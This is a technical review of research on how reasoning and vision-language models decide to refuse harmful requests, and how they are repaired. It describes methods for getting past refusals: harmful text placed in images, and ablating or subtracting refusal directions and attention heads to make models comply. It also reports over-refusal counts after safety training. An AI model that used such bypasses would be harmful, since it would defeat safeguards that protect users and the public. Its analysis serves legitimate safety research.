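*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision-language models with five reasoning models built from them. A language model rated the harm in each output from 0 to 5. The table shows the average rating across ten topics in the MM-SafetyBench test. The image attacks combine a generated scene with harmful words.

| Parent → reasoning model | Typed requests | Image attacks |
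|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL → R1-OneVision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL → MM-Eureka | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2-VL → Mulberry | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| LLaVA (Llama 3) → Mulberry | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → Mulberry | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In the first four pairs, most of the safety loss was on typed requests, because the parents already handled image attacks badly and had less safety to lose there. The paper's headline attack success rates, 28.22% for the parents and 59.52% for the reasoning models, seem to cover typed requests only. The harm ratings reported with them, 1.43 and 3.07, are close to the averages for typed requests, while the parents averaged about 3.5 on image attacks.

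The Llama version of Mulberry became safer only on typed requests. Its rating on image attacks rose more than that of any other model in the table. Fang and colleagues nonetheless describe it as an exception that became safer, and suggest that it could be a model for safer designs. A uniform change in one shared decision stage would have moved the ratings for typed requests and image attacks in the same direction. The difference could be due to poorer recognition of harm in images, a separate mechanism for images, or the jailbreak format of the image test.

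*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Attack success on three jailbreak tests was higher for the reasoning models by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Two other tests measured whether a model notices a danger that arises from the picture and the question together. On one of these, SIUO, Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.00 to 35.93 after reasoning training, although its attack success on the jailbreak tests also rose by 7 to 14 points. It may have become better at recognising harm but less inclined to refuse. Lou and colleagues suggest that long reasoning generally helps with such dangers, but only two of the seven models improved on both tests, and R1-OneVision's SIUO score fell by 12.6 points.

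They then replaced each image with a caption written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table shows attack success on MM-SafetyBench.

| Parent → reasoning model | With image | With caption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → R1-OneVision | 66.5% → 79.6% | 48.2% → 65.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → LLaVA-CoT | 38.5% → 72.3% | 58.5% → 60.1% |
| Kimi-VL → Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.7% → 61.5% | 57.6% → 55.7% |
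| InternVL2.5-8B → MM-Eureka | 59.6% → 60.1% | 48.6% → 50.2% |

All four reasoning models were safer with captions. This fits the earlier evidence that models detect harm less well in pictures, though a caption also states some of what a model would otherwise have to identify from the picture.

The results are more mixed when each model is compared with its parent. R1-OneVision lost about as much safety with captions as with images, as expected if training weakened a shared decision stage. In the Llama and Kimi pairs, safety fell only with images, largely because the parents were less safe with captions. Reasoning training evidently doesn't damage the same stage in every model.

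Excuses in the reasoning trace can't fully explain the unsafe answers here either. On FigStep, a test that puts harmful instructions in an image, 29% to 47% of attacks on five reasoning models produced a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer.

### Why group averages can point the other way

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for reasoning. On multimodal tests, reasoning models had an average safety rate of 0.5633, compared with 0.5383 for the other models. The two groups scored about the same on text. The researchers attribute the multimodal advantage to reasoning, which they think helps a model check the picture against the text.

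The 13 multimodal models come from many developers, and none appears in both an ordinary and a reasoning version, so these groups are not matched pairs. For example, the list includes the thinking version of Kimi-VL but not the model it was trained from, and the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3-VL but not the thinking one.

Suppose that reasoning training lowers every model's safety rate by 0.05, so one developer's model falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and another's from 0.75 to 0.70. A survey that includes only the first developer's ordinary model and the second developer's reasoning model will show rates of 0.50 and 0.70, and reasoning training will appear to make models safer even though it made both less safe.

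Something similar could explain the *DeepSight* result. Closed models in the survey averaged 0.6000 and open ones 0.5450, a gap more than twice as large as the one between reasoning and other models. Even if reasoning had no effect, the reported advantage would appear if the share of closed models were about 45 percentage points higher among reasoning models than among the others. The choice of tests may also matter, since they include SIUO, on which Kimi-VL improved after reasoning training.

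The survey shows that finished reasoning models can be about as safe as other models. Many of these reasoning models had added safety training, but s1.1 did not. *DeepSight* and the matched comparisons therefore address different questions and don't contradict each other.

### Directions taken from the parent

The most direct test of whether a reasoning model reuses its parent's refusal mechanism is to steer it with a direction taken from the parent. Yong and Bach steered s1.1-7B with two directions from its parent, and each could make it refuse, so its decision stage still responds to the parent's signals.

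Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tested refusal more specifically. In two chat models, they identified 200 attention heads that contribute to refusal. They switched these heads off and computed a refusal vector for each layer from the resulting changes in the hidden states. They then added or subtracted these vectors in related reasoning models. The table shows attack success on a set of harmful prompts.

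| Reasoning model | No steering | Vectors subtracted | Vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45% | 75% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% | 87% | 27% |

The vectors work in both directions, which would be unlikely if they only disturbed the model in a general way. But the distilled models are only related to the chat models and were not trained from them. Arditi and colleagues found that, even before chat training, models expressed the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Related models could therefore share the direction because they share their original training, regardless of any later training.

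A base model and the reasoning model trained from it can also contain the same direction but use it differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) shows this for backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. A direction computed in the base model made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect in the base model. The directions computed separately in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

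Yang, Yu and colleagues also tracked the refusal signal through each response. In the reasoning models, it partly followed the chat model's signal during the prompt, then dropped at the first generated token. This drop may reflect wording more than safety, because the distilled models usually begin with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse, and the researchers had chosen the attention heads by their effect on whether a reply starts with "I" or "Sure". In the Llama model, the signal also dropped on harmless prompts. Still, adding the refusal direction at that one token lowered attack success from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 15.0% in the Qwen model, so the state at that token strongly influences the rest of the response.

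Li, Si and colleagues argue that reasoning suppresses the refusal mechanism without removing it. In the same two distilled models, they removed weights that were important for reasoning examples but not for a set of safety examples, and the models gave fewer harmful answers. Removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference. However, random removal can also remove weights that matter for safety, which the researchers' method deliberately spares. The researchers also built the safety set from AdvBench, one of the two datasets they used for testing.

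Probes suggest that a model's recognition of harm is more stable than its decision whether to refuse. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 15 versions of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, each fine-tuned further on harmless data. At the last token of the request, a probe from before the fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the last template token, where the model starts to reason, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced the separation to 60–70% of its original size. That instruction tuning also almost stopped the model from reasoning, so the experiment is closer to the reverse of reasoning training.

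Together, these results suggest that reasoning models reuse the old refusal mechanism, but the transfer experiments only add or subtract a related model's vectors in the reasoning model. A two-way test would ablate the parent model's refusal direction in the reasoning model and the reasoning model's direction in the parent. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B would be a good pair, because s1.1-7B is known to have been trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 1,000 training examples are public.

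## Where reasoning models decide to refuse

Reasoning models seem to keep much of the refusal mechanism of related chat models, but it is less clear where they decide to refuse. Three studies that all tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B variously point to the opening of the reasoning trace, its last few tokens, and the trace and hidden states together.

### One request, several traces

A model that samples its words can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. The two runs are identical until the model samples its first word, so any difference in outcome must come from the words it samples in the reasoning trace or the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the difference comes from the trace.

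They used 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, plus another 500 borderline ones for this test. Four models each wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. A language model then scored each answer without seeing the trace:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is rated 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0 overall, and a detailed, convincing harmful answer scores 1.

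The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the average standard deviation among answers that share a trace. Suppose a model writes two traces, always refusing after one and always answering fully after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the trace determines the outcome. If the model refused half the time after each trace, both figures would be 0.5 and the trace would make no difference.

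| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models, but part of the reduction comes from the small samples. If one of the 25 answers is harmful and scores 1, and the rest are refusals and score 0, the overall standard deviation is about 0.20. The average standard deviation within traces is 0.08, because four of the five traces have only refusals and therefore no variation. This drop would appear even if the harmful answer had nothing to do with its trace.

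For some requests, answers from the same reasoning trace agreed, but different traces led to opposite outcomes. Chance can't explain this pattern. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five groups of five answers would be unanimous for only about one request in a million. The researchers found at least 32 requests with nearly this pattern in each of the two models they examined further.

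Requests whose outcome varies widely between traces are uncommon in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers selected them partly by requiring a standard deviation of at least 0.43. The average in this model is 0.045, so at most about one request in ten can reach that level, and for most requests the outcome hardly varies. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model decided before the trace, since it could reach the same decision during every trace.

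### How the first sentence can settle the outcome

To find where each model decided, the researchers took 32 of its split requests, cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome usually became fixed within the first few sentences, and often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it became fixed gradually over the trace.

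They then had R1-Distill-Llama-8B continue each of several opening sentences 15 times. For a request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the trace began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do this, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same teacher.

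Yamaguchi and colleagues stress how similar such openings are in meaning, yet scores differ widely among the 28 they list for six requests. The 12 that contain the word "user", "asking" or "query" have an average score of 0.02 in the Llama model, compared with 0.70 for the other 16. The model seems to assess the request when the opening presents it as coming from someone else, and to give a harmful answer more often when the opening takes it up as the model's own task. This pattern comes from looking through published examples, so it needs a test on new requests.

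Adding a single word at the start of the reasoning trace can also greatly reduce attack success. When Yang, Yu and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Llama-8B to begin its trace with "Safety", attack success fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. In the Qwen model, it fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. They also trained an artificial token to make the Llama model safer. Attack success was 2.2% with the token at the start of the reasoning, but 41.9% with a token trained in the same way and placed before the request. Intervening at the start of the trace is clearly effective, but that doesn't mean the model normally decides there, because the added word introduces a concern with safety that might not otherwise have appeared.

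### Outcomes that a probe can predict before the trace

For ordinary requests, whether a reasoning model will refuse is largely predictable before it writes any visible reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning trace in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers that saw only the first word did little better than guessing, so the information was in the hidden state.

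The researchers also cut traces to their first 20% and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is

V = 4q(1 − q)

V measures how much the answers disagree, from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 in every model, and a split of 95% to 5% gives a V of about 0.2. In a separate comparison, turning reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests.

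When a reasoning trace appears to weigh whether to refuse, the apparent deliberation usually has no significant effect on the final answer. Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence in the traces as leaning towards refusal, towards an answer, or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once, but 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the final answer. Nearly all the switches that did have an effect moved the outcome towards the new side, so the text of a trace can influence the answer.

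These results may be compatible with the gradual decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B, because the probes compare different requests, whereas resampling compares different runs of the same request. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 requests, always answers another 45, and refuses each of the last ten in half of its runs, depending on its trace. A probe that uses only the request could predict about 95% of outcomes. The trace would still determine the outcome for the last ten, which are the kind of request Yamaguchi and colleagues chose.

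In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found similar results for a decision unrelated to safety, namely whether a reasoning model calls an external tool. A probe could sometimes detect the choice before the model produced its first reasoning token. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model and test, and the model then often justified the new choice in its reasoning trace. Arguments for refusal in a trace are therefore weak evidence that those arguments caused the refusal.

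### Ablating refusal directions in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether a single direction controls refusal in reasoning models, as it does in many chat models. They computed one refusal direction from the template tokens just before the reasoning trace and another from all the tokens in the trace. Because both the refused and the answered requests were harmful or borderline, these directions should reflect the decision to refuse more than the difference between harmful and harmless topics.

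They ablated each direction at every layer and token. The table shows average scores on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | Direction from before the trace | Direction from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The ablations made all four models more harmful, though less consistently than Yamaguchi and colleagues would expect from chat models. In GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the direction from before the trace left 40% of the outputs unfinished, which the researchers scored as 0. The finished outputs must have averaged more than 0.9. The ablation therefore removed refusal from nearly all the outputs the model completed, but it also damaged the model badly.

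Ablating the trace direction typically lowered scores on difficult reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value, so a model that scored 50% would drop to between 35% and 47.5%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models. Another possible reason for the drop is that the ablation disturbs every token of a long calculation, so small errors can build up. Arditi and colleagues found much smaller losses in chat models, but they used different tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues also report no comparison with ablating a random direction.

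The first version of *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* (2025) covered R1-Distill-Llama-8B and called the direction it found within the model's reasoning trace a "caution" direction. The revised version adds that directions from before and within the trace generally have low cosine similarity. Several directions may therefore contribute to refusal, although different directions can also act through the same later computation.

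### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, by Yin, Leong and colleagues, locates the failure at the other end of the trace. The researchers trained a probe that computes

refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state in the last layer and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. They trained it on 256 examples, using only the final token of the markers that close the reasoning. It predicted refusals on held-out examples with more than 95% accuracy.

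They then applied this probe to every token of the prompt and trace. In several models with poor safety, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the refusal score rose gradually to a high plateau, then fell sharply over the closing markers. The researchers call this fall the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall. In the two distilled models the researchers examined most closely, cutting the reasoning short and forcing an immediate answer made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

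Yin, Leong and colleagues conclude that these models detect harm and are set to refuse during the trace, but that something suppresses the refusal at the end. To find the cause, they computed what each attention head alone adds to the hidden state at the cliff, Δh, and gave the head the score w·Δh + b. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal.

Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. For comparison, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's rate was 32.0% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, and 19.0% on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. This is causal evidence that these heads affect the answer. But the researchers report neither a comparison with random heads nor a test of general ability after the removal. They warn that removing many heads can make the output collapse, and a model that writes nonsense would also give fewer harmful answers.

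### Can a probe trained on final tokens read earlier ones?

The plateau is harder to interpret than the cliff because the researchers trained the probe only on final tokens. A hidden state in the middle of a trace is used for something different, such as predicting the next word of an argument, so the vector w may measure something other than what it measures at the final tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues found low similarity between directions from different positions, which makes this a real concern.

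The probe could also succeed by detecting harmful topics alone, because every refused training example was a harmful request from AdvBench and every answered one was a harmless request from a general chat dataset. Its high accuracy on a second set of harmful requests doesn't rule this out. On the plateau, the probe may be detecting recognition of harm, or simply words such as "illegal" in the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, similarly warns that hidden states after the reasoning can contain information copied from the written explanation.

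Other measurements of the same model give a very different curve. Yang, Yu and colleagues tracked a refusal signal that fell at the first generated token, not at the end of the trace. If both sets of measurements captured the decision to refuse, their curves should be much more similar.

Ri and colleagues avoided using one probe for all positions. At each point t in the trace, they compared hidden states from runs that ended in refusal with those from runs that ended in an answer:

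J(t) = ‖m_R(t) − m_A(t)‖² / v(t)

Here m_R and m_A are the two averages, and v is the variation within the groups. J was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end, so the two groups were hard to distinguish in the middle, where the cliff study found a plateau. This doesn't disprove the plateau, because Ri and colleagues' main results are for other models, and the wording of traces varies so much in the middle that v may be large there.

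The reading at the end of the trace is more reliable because it comes from the position used in training. A low score there is consistent with the harmful answers that follow. It is uncertain whether the drop in score reflects a change from an earlier intention to refuse. Researchers could test this by training a separate probe at each position, using only harmful requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

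### Repair with 700 examples

The cliff study also used the size of the fall in refusal score to choose safety training data. An example's misalignment score is its highest refusal score during the trace minus its final score, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives 0.7. The researchers selected the 700 highest-scoring examples from about 40,000 and fine-tuned two distilled models on them. The table gives the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, including those on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

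| Training data | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% | 19.0% | 42.7% |
| Full set | About 40,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 40.7% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 40.8% |
| Chosen by a language model | 5,616 | 4.0% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| Chosen by the cliff | 700 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 41.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of the data this took as 1.7%, while its introduction gives 1.3%. The abstract is right, since 700 out of 40,000 examples is 1.75%.

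The small set worked nearly as well as much larger ones, but the table doesn't include a random set of 700 examples for comparison. Yong and Bach restored most refusals in another reasoning model with 50 safety examples, which they chose without looking for a cliff. Any 700 reasonable examples might have worked, so the repair adds little evidence that the cliff caused the unsafe answers.

### Steering with the trace fixed, removed or rewritten

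In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influence of the reasoning trace from that of the hidden states. They tested only R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which it refused without steering. They computed a refusal direction at the last token before the trace, then subtracted it at every token in one layer to make the model comply.

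| Trace | Steering during the answer | Requests answered | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% | The starting point |
| Original | Yes | 39% | Changed hidden states, with a trace written before steering |
| None | Yes | 70% | Changed hidden states, with no trace to oppose them |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% | Both influences together |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% | The text of the steered trace by itself |

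With the original trace, a direction from the end of the trace gave 43%, about the same as the 39% for the direction from before the trace. The original trace evidently made steering less effective. In the last condition, the model received the steered text without any steering, so the text alone overturned about half of the refusals.

Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that refusal is stored jointly in the trace and the hidden states. If each influence could only overturn refusals by itself, the two together would overturn at most 39% + 48% = 87%, even if they affected entirely different requests. The observed rate was 94%, so a few requests seem to have needed both. This gives some further support to the idea that the influences combine, but a difference of seven requests is too small to rely on.

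The experiment also lacks a condition that removes the trace without steering. If removing the trace alone made the model answer some requests, steering doesn't account for the full 70%. The direction also mixes harm with refusal, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Subtracting it may make the model represent a request as harmless without changing the decision stage.

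The measurements are fairly rough. With 100 requests, sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way for rates near 40% or 50%. The automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 test responses. At least some of the rates come from the best of several layers, so they are somewhat optimistic. One example that the paper presents as compliance ends by recommending that the user learn about defence instead. These problems probably don't explain the differences between 39%, 70% and 94%, but they could explain the difference between 39% and 48%.

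The model's starting refusal rate is also puzzling. Yang, Meier and colleagues report that it refused every harmful request they used from JailbreakBench, which has only 100, so they probably used them all. For the same model and benchmark, the cliff study reports 32.0% attack success, and Yang, Yu and colleagues report 45%. Yang, Meier and colleagues had the model choose the most likely word at each step, whereas sampling can produce rarer answers. Different classifiers could also contribute, but neither factor obviously explains such a large gap.

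### Three results from one model

Despite these problems, the three accounts of R1-Distill-Llama-8B don't contradict each other, since each covers different requests and measures something different.

| Study | Requests | Measure | Where it places refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Chosen because the outcome depends on the trace | Answers after different openings | Early in the trace |
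| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | Harmful, with harmful answers to about a third | Probe scores and removal of heads | End of the trace |
| Yang, Meier and colleagues | Harmful, all refused without steering | Answers under steering | Trace and hidden states |

Two studies appear to conflict on what happens without a full trace. Cutting the trace short led to more refusals in the cliff study, while removing it under steering led to fewer in the study by Yang, Meier and colleagues. The content of the traces can explain the difference, since many in the cliff study would have ended in harmful answers, while all of those in the other study had ended in refusals. A trace can therefore push the answer toward refusal or away from it.

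A simple sum shows how all three accounts could be true. Suppose the model refuses if the total of several influences is above 0. The harmful request contributes 3, a trace that leans towards refusal adds 2, and one that leans towards an answer subtracts 2. The suppressing heads subtract 1, and steering subtracts 3. These numbers are invented, but they put the five conditions in the right order:

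| Condition | Total | Requests answered in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original trace, no steering | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 | 0% |
| Original trace, steering | 3 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 1 | 39% |
| Steered trace, no steering | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | 48% |
| No trace, steering | 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 | 70% |
| Steered trace, steering | 3 − 2 − 1 − 3 = −3 | 94% |

In the same sum, the first sentence can determine the outcome by setting which kind of trace follows. Without steering, the total is 4 with one trace and 0 with the other. Switching off the suppressing heads raises the 0 to 1, so the model refuses. An early choice and later suppression of refusal can therefore both affect the final decision. Because so many of the numbers were chosen freely, the match shows only that the findings are compatible, not that the model works this way.

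### A new mechanism or a new route

The words in a reasoning trace can affect the answer only through the hidden states the model computes from them. Storing part of a refusal in text therefore doesn't require a second decision stage, because the trace could supply an additional signal to the stage that already responds to the request.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the evidence better supports a refusal signal shared with a related chat model than a separate mechanism in the reasoning trace. Refusal vectors from the chat model make R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuse more or less often, so it still responds to the older signal. A direction taken from before the trace also changes both the trace and the answer. The main evidence against a shared signal comes from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who found that ablating the direction from the trace had three times the effect of ablating the direction from before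 it. The trace could have its own mechanism, or its direction could just contain a purer version of the shared signal.

It is less clear whether safety behaviours share one mechanism in models that learned to reason about safety policies. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports three separate directions in GPT-OSS-120B. The first represents harm before the reasoning starts, the second a mismatch between the request and the reasoning trace, and the third refusal. The refusal direction separated the examples best, but steering with it had unreliable effects. The mismatch direction has no obvious counterpart in a chat model, which has no reasoning trace to compare with the request. It could be a new mechanism, or it could add information to the same refusal decision that chat models make.

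An experiment with fixed traces could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would give R1-Distill-Llama-8B the same request with two different traces, one that normally leads to refusal and one that normally leads to an answer. They would ablate the chat model's refusal direction only while the model processes the closing markers and generates its answer. If both traces led to the same outcome, the trace would be affecting refusal through that direction. If the outcomes still differed and the model otherwise worked normally, the trace would be affecting refusal through another mechanism.

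## Whether one repair covers every input and reasoning mode

If developers repair a model with one kind of data and it also becomes safer on another kind, the two must have something in common inside the model. A single repair can mean three different things. Developers can change the weights using text alone. They can keep the weights and make one change while the model runs, as MARS does when it adds a text direction to hidden states. Or they can add a separate model that checks every input, whatever its form. Such a filter could work perfectly without showing how the protected model refuses.

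### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried the first kind of repair on two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters. They used unlearning, a form of training meant to remove a behaviour, and changed only the backbone. Using typed prompts, they minimised

loss = −0.5·A + B + C

A is the negative log of the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. Because A has a minus sign in front of it, the loss falls as that answer becomes less likely. For example, if the probability drops from 50% to 1%, A rises from 0.7 to 4.6 and the loss falls by about 2. B is the negative log of the probability of a stock refusal, and C measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary questions have moved from the original ones. Because of B, the model also learns to refuse, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean that it has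 lost any harmful knowledge.

The table shows attack success before and after this training, according to a separate safety model.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful requests | 16.2% → 6.0% | 12.2% → 5.9% |
| Harmless-sounding text with the harmful part in an image | 75.7% → 7.5% | 54.9% → 2.1% |
| Mixed text-and-image jailbreaks | 37.5% → 1.8% | 40.7% → 1.6% |

The training data contained no images, so the last two rows show transfer. For the attacks in the second row, three human raters found a similar fall for LLaVA-1.5, from 92% to 8%.

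Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that unlearning with images has no added benefit. Their evidence is weak because the image version used only FigStep, a small dataset with a single visual style. That version left attack success at 28.5% on the second test in LLaVA-1.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of image jailbreaks lowered the rate to 7.9%, about as low as text-only unlearning did. However, training on text alone took about 2 hours, compared with 14 with images.

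After retraining, LLaVA-1.5 answered ordinary questions about images as accurately as before, but a model that scores answer quality rated its replies to harmless typed questions at 0.31, down from 0.49. Neither measure shows whether the model now refuses harmless requests that resemble the attacks. One attack asks the model to extract the objects in the image and teach the user to make each of them. The retrained model might refuse that wording even with a picture of a cake, in which case it would have learned nothing about harmful pictures.

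### The same repair in both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the same loss to three models that connect images to the backbone in different ways. LLaVA-1.5 uses a simple projector, InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS has extra attention layers throughout the backbone that read image features. They trained one copy of each model on text alone and another on image jailbreaks alone, to test whether the effects transfer from text to images and from images to text.

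Text-only training again protected the models against images. Attack success on FigStep fell below 5% in all three, and from 86% to about 1% in LLaVA-1.5. Training on image jailbreaks protected typed requests less evenly:

| Model | Typed requests not refused | Answers that a safety model rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6% → 40.3% | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2% → 3.1% | 15.3% → 2.8% |
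| IDEFICS | 100% → 31.9% | 31.9% → 9.7% |

Transfer from images to text looks weaker than transfer from text to images, but the tests also differ. The typed set has 72 prompts the researchers wrote themselves, including a question about the materials needed for controlled demolitions in mining. A good model should answer some of these prompts, yet the first column counts every answer as a failure. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how tightly each design joins images and text, but they tested only one model of each design, so other differences between the models could also be responsible.

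The researchers also trained only the image encoder, or only the parts connecting it to the backbone, and found no improvement on typed requests. In LLaVA this was inevitable, because text without a picture bypasses those parts.

After text-only training, the models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of harmful requests drawn as images in 11 styles, including role play and several languages. A safety model rated 16% to 39% of the answers harmful. The repair therefore covered FigStep's style of written picture but not others. The true rate of harmful answers is uncertain because human raters found that the safety model missed about three quarters of the harmful answers from retrained models, while the non-refusal figures include broken text.

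Their own method, CrossInf, trains only the parts of the backbone that most affect how the model handles the other kind of input, which it identifies with a small sample of that input. After image-only training with CrossInf, the safety model rated 1.4% of LLaVA's answers to typed requests harmful, down from 13.9%. The share of answers that were not refusals rose slightly, to 43.1%, which the researchers attribute to broken replies. Ability suffered most in IDEFICS, where ordinary image-only unlearning cut accuracy on everyday questions about pictures from 23.7% to 11.5%, a loss that CrossInf avoided.

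Balaji and colleagues also asked how text-only training could protect LLaVA against harmful pictures. They compared its hidden states before and after training using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, and got 0.95 for harmful pictures. They infer that training moved the boundary between refusing and answering without changing how the model represents pictures, which would fit a shared decision stage. But CKA subtracts the average hidden state before comparing, so it would still be exactly 1 if training had added the same refusal vector to the state of every harmful picture. A high value therefore can't rule out this kind of change, which is the kind steering makes.

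### English examples and shared neurons

Another repair changes far fewer weights. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored neurons by activity, much as *SafeNexus* did, and selected those that respond to harm in both pictures and typed text. Of these, they kept only the neurons shared between English and at least one of five other languages. They trained just these neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters, on English safety examples.

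Four languages, Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian, appeared in neither the search nor the training. The table shows average attack success on them.

| Model | Harm mainly in the image | Harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% → 3.2% | 33.0% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 23.0% → 5.5% | 18.6% → 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2% → 13.0% | 21.3% → 8.5% |

Much of the repair's benefit carried over to new languages, but unevenly. On Norwegian requests with mainly visual harm, the attack success rate against Llama rose from 9.5% to 11.1%, and on similar Finnish requests the rate against Qwen3-VL was still 20.6% after the repair. The benefit also extended to tests outside the training data, such as FigStep, where the rate against Qwen3-VL fell from 7.2% to 0.6%.

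Every training example paired an image with English text, so the results don't show whether a repair made with text alone also works on images. The paper nonetheless presents them as transfer across both languages and input types.

The most useful control trained the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Across all ten languages, this achieved 49% to 63% of the reduction in attack success that came from training the selected neurons, depending on the model and the type of harm. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, also lowered average attack success across the ten languages, although both raised it in Javanese on a separate test of Qwen3-VL. Much of the transfer evidently comes from the English examples themselves and doesn't require special neurons. The selected neurons did better, but the researchers matched the random ones only by layer,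 as in *SafeNexus*.

The training had little effect on ability, changing MMMU scores by less than 2 points. Its effect on over-refusal differed by model. Of 218 harmless questions about images, Gemma refused 4 before training and 20 afterwards, while Qwen3-VL went from 15 to 14. Full fine-tuning on the same examples raised Gemma's refusals to 19, so the increase probably came from the examples rather than the choice of neurons.

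### Learned inputs and the silent safety layers

A repair can also add something to the input without changing any of the model's weights. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two such additions, called security tensors. One is a series of 100 to 300 artificial tokens placed between the image and the text. The other is a fixed pattern added to every image.

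First they looked for layers where the backbone of Llama 3.2 Vision distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. At each layer they compared hidden states at the last token and calculated

gap = average similarity of two harmless requests − average similarity of a harmless and a harmful request

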